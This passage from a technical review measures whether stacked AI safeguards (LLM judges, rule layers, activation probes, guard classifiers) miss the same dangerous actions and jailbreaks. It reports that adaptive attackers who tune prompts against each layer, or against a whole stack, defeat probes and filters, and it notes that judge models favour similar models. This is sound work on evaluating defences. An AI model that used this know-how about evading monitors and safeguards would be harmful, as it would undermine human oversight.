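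A stack can have a high $n_{\text{mult}}$ and still be unsafe. If the attacker sends only the hard attacks from the example, the misses become independent and $n_{\text{mult}}$ rises from 1.3 to 2, but ten times as many attacks get through. Yang makes the same point about a layer of fixed rules that missed more than half the dangerous actions in one set of cases. The measure helps developers choose which layers to combine, but they still have to report the joint miss rate.

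### Three kinds of joint failure

All these measures assume that both layers faced the same attacks. That is easy to arrange with a fixed set of fingerprints, but people attacking language models usually adapt their prompts to each defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows that researchers can then end up measuring three different things.

| What the tester measures | How | What it can tell a developer |
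|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attack each layer separately, with prompts tuned to that layer | Which harmful requests an attacker can get past each layer |
| Joint misses | Give every layer the same prompts | How much the layers' misses overlap on those prompts |
| Success against the stack | Tune prompts against all the layers working together | How often such an attacker would succeed in practice |

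Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests. Prompts tuned to layer A get 60 of them answered, prompts tuned to layer B also get 60 answered, and 50 requests are on both lists. This doesn't show that the joint miss rate is 50%, because different prompts defeated each layer. If A flags strange strings of characters and B flags harmful meaning, B may still catch a fluent prompt that passes A. Perhaps only five of the 50 requests have a prompt that passes both. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work described defences as failing "on the same inputs" when the inputs were different.

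Shared vulnerability can also be lower than the overlap on identical prompts. For example, two filters that never block anything let through exactly the same prompts. But automated attacks involve some luck, so separate attacks on the two filters will succeed on somewhat different requests, making the filters appear to differ.

Neither measurement predicts how well an attacker will do against the assembled stack. The attacker needs a single prompt that passes every layer, and such a prompt may not exist even if different prompts can get the same request past each layer separately. But an attacker who tunes a prompt to both layers at once may succeed where prompts tuned to one of them failed. Layers can also interfere with each other. If one adds instructions to the prompt or rewrites it, the later layers receive input that wasn't used when they were tested alone. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments,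 wherever the test could detect a difference, the assembled stack did worse than the separate attacks implied.

LivDet measures its whole-system rate, IAPAR, by running complete systems on a fixed set of spoofs. The rate reflects any interference between the layers, but it doesn't account for a forger who keeps adjusting the copy until the system accepts it.

### Controls

A raw correlation between two layers' misses can come from the attack, the requests or the grading as well as from the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran their attacks on the model with no safeguards. An attack succeeds only if it passes the filter and the model gives a harmful answer, so two filters that block nothing will have a phi of 1 with each other and with the undefended model. Without that comparison, a tester might mistake two inactive filters for two working ones with the same weakness.

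The undefended run also helps interpret block rates. One probe in their study blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts on one model but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

To measure how much agreement to expect when the layers contribute nothing, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the undefended model several times with different random seeds and computed phi between the runs. Phi was well above zero because some requests were easy to get answered every time. When a tester attacks two layers separately, their phi is therefore evidence of a shared weakness only if it exceeds this baseline. The tester also needs to use different seeds for each layer. In an earlier version of the study, layers that didn't affect the search could share a random sequence and replay the same attack, so they agreed for reasons unrelated to the defences. Two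 runs may also be too few. On one model, the first two runs gave a phi of 0.50, but adding a third lowered the average to 0.30 and changed the conclusion.

Another control is to group attacks by difficulty and measure the overlap within each group. In the 90/10 example, phi is 0.42 overall but zero among both the easy and the hard attacks, so difficulty explains all of the correlation. To avoid circular reasoning, the tester should judge difficulty without using the two layers being compared. Yang uses the share of the other layers that miss an attack, while Alotaibi and Ahmed use how often the attack succeeds against the undefended model.

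In Yang's data, difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses among LLM judges, depending mainly on which other layers defined it. If those layers are also LLM judges, an attack may count as "hard" only because it exploits something that all LLM judges get wrong. Grouping by difficulty then hides the shared weakness the tester was looking for. The stack in the example misses 3.6% of attacks whether or not the tester controls for difficulty, because the control only helps to explain the overlap.

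Researchers also need to check the grader, usually another language model, that decides whether an answer was harmful. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same grader identical prompts twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of pairs. Two layers that return the same answer could therefore get different verdicts. To prevent this, Alotaibi and Ahmed had the grader judge each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict wherever that answer appeared. When they split one set of repeated verdicts in two and compared the halves, phi averaged 0.93, so even layers that behaved identically would have appeared to differ slightly if graded separately.

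The grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader judged 167 of those harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have made the defences look better than they were. In a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases, a human annotator, one of the two authors, found more successful attacks than the automated graders did.

A tester should also decide before seeing the results whether escalating an action to a human reviewer counts as catching it. One judge in Yang's study missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if escalation counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. Changing the rule reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that escalated most. The right choice depends on whether a reviewer is available and would decide correctly. Yang had no data on this, so the study reports the results under both rules.

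Finally, testers need to log which model actually answered. Yang requested one version of a judge, but the provider used an older version for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording the model's name.

### How many attacks does a test need?

Joint misses are rare if a stack works well, so a test may find none. If the true joint miss rate is $J$ and the tester tries $n$ separately drawn attacks, the chance of seeing no joint miss is $(1-J)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

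$$J_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 attacks produce no joint miss, we can be 95% confident only that the joint miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a joint miss, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. If any joint miss occurs, establishing the same upper limit takes more attacks.

In Yang's internal set of 129 dangerous actions, the rule layer and any single judge never missed the same action. By the formula, this only puts each pair's joint miss rate below about 2.3%. The rule layer missed eight of the 129 actions, so only those eight could have been joint misses. Suppose a judge misses 10% of actions overall. If the two layers were independent, the judge would catch all eight 43% of the time. If its miss rate on these eight were twice as high, at 20%, it would still catch them all 17% of the time. A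 clean result on eight actions therefore does little to distinguish independence from this degree of correlation.

When the second layer is expensive, as a human reviewer is, a tester can send it only the attacks that the first layer missed. If the first layer misses 5%, the tester still needs about 3,000 attacks to show that the joint failure rate is below 0.1%, but the second layer has to check only about 150 of them. However, 3,000 rewordings of 30 jailbreaks don't count as 3,000 separate attacks, because a layer that misses one wording of a jailbreak will probably miss many of the others.

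Phi is also unstable when misses are rare. If two layers each miss two attacks out of 100, phi is −0.02 when they have no misses in common, 0.49 when they share one and 1 when they share both. One attack can change the result from apparent independence to strong correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed had this problem with a classifier that let through about 1% of attacks on one model. Comparing its misses across pairs of repeated runs gave phi values of −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. This kind of measurement therefore works better on weak defences than on the strong ones developers most need to assess.

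For the same reason, failing to detect a correlation doesn't establish independence. Showing independence requires an equivalence test, in which the tester sets limits on how much dependence would be negligible and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within them. Yang set limits of 0.5 and 2 on the odds ratio, which is the odds that B misses an attack when A misses it, divided by the odds that B misses it when A catches it. The odds ratio is 1 under independence and 18.5 in the 90/10 example.

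None of the four pairings of the rule layer with a judge met this standard, but none showed a significant correlation either. For one pair, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10, which is compatible with negative dependence, independence or a strong overlap. All four pairs passed a looser test that required the absolute value of phi to be below 0.30, but so did two LLM judges whose misses were clearly related. Yang had planned the comparison with those two judges as a check on the looser test, and rejected the test because they passed it. Yang concluded that "Independence was not established."

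### Weighing misses against false alarms

A joint miss rate doesn't show whether a second layer is worth its false alarms. Researchers in speaker verification, which checks identity by voice, have a measure that combines the two. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, introduced the tandem detection cost function for systems with a spoof detector and a voice matcher, and a 2020 paper simplified it. In slightly different notation, the simplified version is

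$$\text{t-DCF} = C_{\text{user}}\,\pi_{\text{user}}\,R + C_{\text{imp}}\,\pi_{\text{imp}}\,I + C_{\text{spoof}}\,\pi_{\text{spoof}}\,J$$

$R$ is the share of genuine users rejected, $I$ the share of ordinary impostors accepted, and $J$ the share of spoofs accepted. Each $C$ is the cost of one such error. Each $\pi$ is a prior, the share of attempts that the evaluator expects to come from genuine users, ordinary impostors or spoofs, regardless of their shares in the test data.

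The function calculates $R$, $I$ and $J$ from separate tests of the detector and the matcher. It uses the same formulas as the fingerprint model described earlier, including the product rule for spoofs, so it too assumes independence.

To see how the priors matter, take the earlier detector that passes 10% of spoofs and rejects 2% of live users, and the matcher that accepts 60% of spoofs and rejects 2% of genuine users. Assume that the matcher accepts 1% of impostors. Kinnunen and colleagues' banking illustration sets the cost of rejecting a customer at 1 and of accepting an impostor or spoof at 10, and assumes that 99% of attempts without spoofing come from real customers. With those values, the average cost per attempt is:

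| Spoofs as a share of attempts | Matcher alone | Matcher and detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.046 |
| 5% | 0.320 | 0.068 |

The detector cuts the cost by almost four-fifths if spoofs are common, but makes the system worse if they are rare, because turning away customers then costs more than the fraud it prevents. When Kinnunen and colleagues applied the function to the ten best detectors from each of two earlier competitions, some ranked differently than they had when tested alone.

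Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, defend treating the spoofing detector and the speaker matcher as independent, since the two do different jobs and typically use different features and training data. They concede that running both on the same recordings will create some dependence, but say they assume independence mainly for a practical reason, which is that one group can then test detectors and another test matchers, even on different data. They recommend checking the effect of dependence when both sets of scores are available, and leave a deeper study to later work.

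In the example, the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 6%, but the true rate could be as high as 10%, the detector's own miss rate. With spoofs at 5% of attempts, the cost of the two-layer system could be as high as 0.088 instead of 0.068. That difference wouldn't change the decision to use the detector, but it could change which of two similar detectors looks better.

Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024) remove the assumption in *a-DCF*. They keep the costs and priors but measure $R$, $I$ and $J$ directly on the complete system, which only has to produce one score for each attempt. This also works for systems that merge their layers' scores, where the product rule doesn't apply. They advise against the common alternative of pooling impostors and spoofs into one error rate, because the result then depends on how many of each the test includes.

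The same approach works for an AI stack, with one term for harmless requests blocked and another for attacks missed. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack. A developer is considering a second layer like the first in the 90/10 example, which would block about 1% more of the harmless requests. Under the product rule, the layer is worth adding if missing an attack is at least 140 times as bad as blocking a harmless request. With the true joint miss rate, the threshold is about 240 times.

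## Do AI safeguards miss the same cases when nobody adapts to them?

Yang tested a gate for agents' actions that combined a layer of 174 written rules with four LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every layer judged the same 1,119 actions, of which 560 were labelled dangerous enough to block, 379 harmless, and 180 as calling for a warning. Yang left the warning cases out of both error rates.

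The judges received each action without its human-written description, because the description often revealed the right answer. When Yang showed the descriptions to a fifth judge, the number of actions it missed in one set of 87 dangerous actions fell from five to zero.

### Two judges, or a judge and some rules

Two judges missed the same actions far more often than the product rule predicts, while the rules and a judge came close to the prediction:

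| Pair | Miss rates alone | Product rule | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Opus caught almost 90% of dangerous actions overall, but only about half of the 59 that Haiku missed. The rules were the weakest of these three layers on their own, yet they caught 52 of the 59 actions that Opus missed.

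These figures count an action as caught if a layer escalated it to a human reviewer. The next table covers every pair and uses the stricter count, in which an escalation is a miss:

| Pairs | φ | $n_{\text{mult}}$ | Floor of $n_{\text{mult}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (6 pairs) | 0.33 to 0.60 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rules and a judge (4 pairs) | −0.03 to 0.05 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

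The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges and for none of the pairs that included the rules. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers. Counting escalations as catches widened the ranges of $n_{\text{mult}}$ slightly, to 1.21–1.57 for pairs of judges and 1.80–2.13 for the rules paired with a judge.

The pattern also held when Yang repeated the test with older versions of Sonnet and Opus. The overlap changed much less than the miss rates did. Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5, but pairs of judges were still equivalent to 1.20–1.37 layers, and the rules with a judge to 1.88–2.18.

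### Are the rules really independent of the judges?

The actions came from three sets. The developers had tuned the rules on the first set and patched them whenever a case in the second exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two sets. The third set covers areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains. The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in that set, or 52.9%.

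The judges had the opposite strengths. Yang's published correlations imply that Opus missed only one of those 87 actions and that no judge missed more than four, if escalations count as catches. Pooling the three sets therefore creates some negative dependence, as one mixture of fingerprint copies did earlier, and this raises the product rule's estimate:

| Dangerous actions | Rules missed | Opus missed | Product rule | Both missed |
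|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two sets (473) | 29 | 58 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Third set (87) | 46 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All (560) | 75 | 59 | 7.9 | 7 |

When the product rule is applied to each part of the data separately, it predicts about four joint misses, but seven occurred. It predicts 5.5 for the rules and Haiku, which had nine, and 7.2 for the rules and Sonnet, which had ten. So the product rule matches the pooled data closely partly because of how the sets happened to be mixed.

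Yang also analysed the pairs separately for each set. The odds ratios for the rules and a judge ranged from 1.7 to 4.0, but there were too few joint misses to distinguish any of them from 1, the value under independence. For pairs of judges, they ranged from 7 to 43. The rules probably overlap with the judges a little, but much less than the judges do with each other. This fits the failed equivalence tests described earlier.

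Results were less favourable on another team's set of 558 risky pieces of code, most of which every layer missed. On the scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own sets. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Much of the overlap between the rules and the judges seems to come from code that was hard for every layer.

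Low overlap doesn't make the rules a good safeguard either, as their misses on the third set show. Nobody in this study adapted an attack to the layers. An attacker who knew the rules could write a command that none of them matches, leaving only the judges to catch it.

### Judges from different companies

Using judges from different companies is an obvious way to make them less alike, and at first this seemed to help in Yang's data. GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model was equivalent to 1.40–1.57 layers, compared with 1.21–1.32 for two Claude models.

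But GPT-5.5 had escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, far more than any other judge, and had let only eight through outright. If escalations count as misses, its pairs fall to 1.34–1.44 layers and the gap roughly halves. This was one of the five conclusions that changed with how escalations were counted. Much of the apparent benefit of a second vendor came from GPT-5.5 escalating hard cases, which helps only if a human reviewer is there to decide them.

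Yang then added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and tested it on two of the three sets. When it was paired with each of the other four judges, each pair was equivalent to 1.26–1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude models. The pair with GPT-5.5 had the lowest value. Yang withdrew an earlier conclusion that mixing judges from different companies recovers some independence.

The DeepSeek judge's false alarms followed a different pattern from its misses. The judge and the rules each blocked 17 of 246 harmless actions. They had six of these in common, compared with about one expected by chance, and all six were commands that look like probing or data theft. The other judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules. Six cases are too few to generalise from, but they illustrate why it helps to measure overlap in false alarms separately from overlap in misses.

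*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar overlap in a larger panel. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored them against the majority answer of 100 human annotators. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

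The average φ between two judges was 0.39. Kohli used it to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\varphi}$ is their average correlation. The nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above about 2.6. This measure applies to averaged votes, so its values aren't comparable with $n_{\text{mult}}$. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even a system that needed only one of the nine judges to be right would have failed on 5.1% of the pairs.

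Pairs of judges from the same family had an average correlation (φ) of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The panel had only two same-family pairs, so the comparison is weak. Still, the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of errors across vendors. It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33%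 of the time.

Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. A safeguard that can only block or allow has only one way to miss an attack, so these percentages can't be converted into joint miss rates. They do show that models from different companies tend to be wrong in the same way.

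After accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors somewhat more often than models from different companies, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points on HELM. A shared architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face, where that information was available.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a hiring process that resembles a stack of many safeguards. Each firm uses a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants for the same position, then interviews its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but with the language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of this is shared error, but multiplying the firms' rejection rates would give a figure about 60 times too low.

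Similarity also matters when one model judges another's output. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that tended to make the same mistakes they did. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's answers as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

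This bias remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy. It could weaken a stack in which a judge reviews the work of a similar model. Yang's test couldn't detect that problem, because the actions were prewritten test cases, not the work of the agent under review.

### Hard cases, shared habits or wrong labels?

Some of the overlap between judges must come from cases that are hard for any safeguard. The share that difficulty explains in Yang's data, given earlier as 32% to 62%, was highest when difficulty was measured using only the other two judges. It was lower when the rules were included, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge. The data don't show which figure is right.

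Yang also checked whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, explained why two judges missed the same cases. They seemed not to, since disguised actions got past both judges less often than plain ones did. However, the strictest version of this test had at most three joint misses for each pair of judges, and nobody had designed the disguises to fool these judges.

Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed and found that difficulty explained far less. If the judges had erred independently at each level of difficulty, their majority vote would have been correct about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points above the actual result. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of this shortfall, or 14% with ten finer levels.

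The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a question can be easy for people and hard for every language model. Such a question is easy by Kohli's measure, while a similar action would be hard by Yang's.

Kohli's results contain signs that the judges share a bias. When all nine judges were wrong, they called the sentences contradictory in about half of their wrong answers, although contradiction was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

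Wrong labels can also make models appear to share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. For six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

The equivalent in Yang's data would be a harmless action labeled "dangerous." Good judges would all let it through, which would count as a joint miss. If the developers had also patched the rules to match that label, the rules would appear to catch a danger the judges had missed. Such errors would exaggerate both the overlap in the judges' misses and the value of the rules.

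Yang's third set is the best protected against this problem. An independent annotator relabelled its 224 original cases without seeing the first labels, and the final set kept only cases where the two labels agreed. The judges' misses were still correlated, with a median φ of 0.53, but this is based on very few misses.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

The two large 2025 studies found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve, which gives developers little reason to expect the overlap to shrink with each generation. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of HELM, two models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models did. That increase is several times the effect of two models coming from the same company.

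Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Their measure adjusts for the fact that two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, taking into account the probability each gives to every answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For two safeguards that only block or allow and have equal miss rates, κ equals φ. κ rose with accuracy on both sets of questions, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

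Better models may make more similar errors because they have only the hard questions left to get wrong. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty explains little of the trend. Wrong answer keys could explain more. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong, every model is marked wrong on those questions, and models otherwise err independently. Then φ is 0.02 for two models that each get half of the remaining questions wrong, but 0.19 for two that each get 8% wrong, because the questions with wrong keys make up a fifth of the second pair's errors. Goel and colleagues used two question sets, one of which was MMLU-Pro, where the 2024 study had found wrong keys.

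The repeats of Knight and Leveson's experiment that Ghanem cites include two 2026 studies that tested language models on programming. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. They chose problems of moderate difficulty and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. For each pair of faulty programs, they then compared which of the remaining tests each program failed.

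On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The average overlap score was also higher on edge cases, at 3.39 compared with 2.04, but this overstates the difference. The score increases with the number of tests (it equals the correlation φ multiplied by the square root of one less than that number), and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Converted to φ, the increase is only from about 0.7 to 0.8. The calculation also treats all tests as equally hard, so some of this correlation arises because some tests are harder for both members of a pair.

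They also let groups of programs vote on each output. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, three voting together 90%, and five 91%. These improvements were 43% to 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. Groups from a single model achieved only 24% to 27%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

In this study, the failures of stronger models were less correlated. One possible reason, based on inspection of the programs, is that weaker models often made the same simple mistakes, which the strongest models avoided. On one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time.

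This doesn't directly contradict the 2025 findings, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while Nogueira and colleagues compared each strong model with all the others, including weak ones. The least correlated pair in the Nogueira study was GPT-OSS, which was fully correct on 80% of the programs that passed the basic tests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was correct on 45%. A strong and a weak model may well fail on different cases, but the weak one then adds little. No pair of models was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone. The study also left out the largest models, so it can't show how often frontier models fail on the same cases.

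*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) included stronger models and returned to the original missile-interceptor problem. The researchers asked for 69 programs from 23 models in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed a 200-case entry test like Knight and Leveson's, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

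That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the tenfold excess in the 1986 experiment, but it is distorted by one very poor program that failed on more than 10,000 inputs, so many of its failures would have coincided with another program's by chance. The pairwise results show much stronger dependence. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and many of those pairs combined programs from different companies' tools. Most of the faulty programs drew the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

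Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But when two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, $m_{2|1}$ is 100%, so the second would add nothing as a layer in a stack.

The most recent study of errors across models is *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), which tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together. It tested 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. Pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than expected, even after the study accounted for tempting wrong options by using the other models' answers as a baseline.

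They then collected up to 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much the models' writing differed. One method compared the meaning of the responses. The other used a file compressor, since texts that share patterns take less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. To remove the effect of how often each character appears, they compared the result with scrambled versions of the same texts.

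Unlike differences in meaning, the compression measure predicted which models would fail together, but only weakly, with a correlation of −0.22 after controlling for meaning and accuracy. Excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar, but still above chance. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

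## What changes when an attacker adapts to the stack?

Yang tested the layers without anyone trying to beat them, and warns that the results "bound nothing about an attacker who targets the joint miss set", meaning the attacks that every layer lets through. An adaptive attacker needs only one of those attacks and can keep changing the prompt until it gets past every layer, whereas a test on a fixed list of attacks shows how often the stack fails on average.

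Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested three combinations of defences against images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Two combined components designed to work together, and the third combined three independent defences. An adaptive attacker defeated all three combinations, and every component, with only small changes to the images. *STACK* (2025), a study of language models by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that a pipeline of safeguards that stopped conventional attacks failed against an attack that targeted its layers in turn.

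### Attacks that don't adapt

Stacks can do very well if the attacker ignores them. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, started with 19 published jailbreaks and kept five that worked well on unprotected models. They then ran those five against combinations of 15 defences. Depending on the jailbreak, the attacker had between five and 80 tries at each harmful request. The table shows how much of the jailbreaks' original success remained, averaged over the five jailbreaks and two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5:

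| Classifiers | Success remaining with each alone | Product rule | Measured with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and WildGuard, checking prompts | 46% and 20% | 9% | 13% |
| LlamaGuard and WildGuard, checking answers | 33% and 29% | 10% | 16% |

Multiplying averages is a rough calculation, but it suggests that these classifiers overlap somewhat and that combining them still helps a lot. The three combinations that Luo and Han recommend cut the jailbreaks' success by 87% to 97% on these two models, and by 85% to 100% on the much newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

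Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks on unprotected models may have left out attacks that target particular defences. Their figures apply to an attacker who picks a known jailbreak and repeats it regardless of the safeguards in place.

### Seven layers and an attacker who knows them

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the opposite case. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 that is easy to jailbreak, and later repeated the experiment on Llama 2, a model of the same size and age that is much harder to jailbreak. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and used an automated search to tune a separate prompt for each request against each layer. They ran each search three times with different random seeds. The attacker knew how the layers worked and had full access to the model.

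The table gives the share of attempts on Vicuna that ended in a harmful answer. "Plain" means the request as written, "fixed" means one published jailbreak that the attacker reused unchanged, and "tuned" means prompts from the search.

| Layer | How it works | Plain | Fixed | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7% | 32% | 74% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that make the model readier to refuse | 3% | 13% | 75% |
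| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 3% | 32% | 75% |
| Anomaly check | Looks for unusual pieces of text, without using a model | 7% | 32% | 74% |
| Mid-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 3% | 29% | 73% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| Voting layer | Runs four slightly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority, refusal or not | 3% | 5% | 65% |
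| Guard model | A separate classifier that checks the prompt and the answer | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The likelihood filter blocked every prompt in the fixed attack and none of the tuned ones. A stack's joint miss rate can't exceed the miss rate of any single layer, so any stack that includes this filter would have a joint miss rate of 0% against the fixed attack. But an attacker who tuned prompts to all six layers other than the guard model at once, including this filter, got harmful answers to 57% of the requests.

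Adaptation defeated the mid-layer probe just as thoroughly. The probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain requests but none of the 300 tuned prompts. Lowering its threshold a little wouldn't have helped, because even the highest-scoring tuned prompt was well below it. The threshold already blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which resemble the harmful ones, although Alotaibi and Ahmed had set it to block about 1% of ordinary instructions.

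Only the guard model substantially reduced the success of tuned prompts. The voting layer had a smaller effect that is unlikely to be due to chance, and the other five layers had no detectable effect.

### Do the layers share a weakness?

If the same requests get past two layers that the attacker targeted separately, the layers might share a weakness. Among the six weaker layers, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs. That is as high as the correlation between the LLM judges in Yang's study, and without a control it would look like strong evidence of a shared weakness.

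But in the control described earlier, three runs against the unprotected model agreed at an average φ of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of layers were above that level and ten were below. The largest excess was 0.026, which is smaller than the spread of the three estimates behind the average, from 0.56 to 0.66.

Each run against the unprotected model succeeded on about 74% of requests. If the runs were independent, two runs would both succeed on 55% of requests. A φ of 0.62 implies that they both succeeded on about 67%, because they tended to succeed on the same easy requests.

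Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured difficulty directly, by how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Controlling for it reduced the average φ between the weaker layers from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explains 71% of the association. A second estimate, from a statistical model fitted to all the attempts, was 83%.

This doesn't show that the layers are independent. Independent layers would have a φ near zero, and these layers let through many of the same requests.

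The results don't show a shared mechanism either. Layers agreed with each other no more than runs without any layers did. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected to find a shared mechanism because every layer surrounds the same model, and a prompt that gets the model to drop its refusals might also mislead the probes and filters that depend on it. One may still exist, since the typical 95% interval for one pair was 0.34 wide and the study could have missed a moderate extra overlap.

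The two probes are the pair most likely to share a mechanism, since they read the same model and were trained on the same examples. They had the highest φ, both before and after the adjustment for difficulty. But the early-layer probe was mostly a topic detector. It separated two sets of harmless prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Neither probe blocked any tuned prompts on Vicuna, so their agreement is weak evidence of how two working probes would fail.

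Testing the idea properly would mean changing the model while keeping the layers the same. If the model is the common cause, making it refuse more reliably should reduce the correlation between the layers.

### Layers that agree because they do nothing

Testing every layer on the same prompts removes differences caused by luck in separate searches. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from one full round of searches, 100 for each of the seven layers and 100 for the unprotected model, and ran all 800 through every layer.

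On Vicuna, the φ between the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe was 1.00 only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. The anomaly check blocked seven prompts and the mid-layer probe blocked 30, so their results were almost identical to each other and to using no safeguard at all. Because these four of the seven safeguards were close to inactive, their agreement provides no evidence about how likelihood filters or probes fail when they are working.

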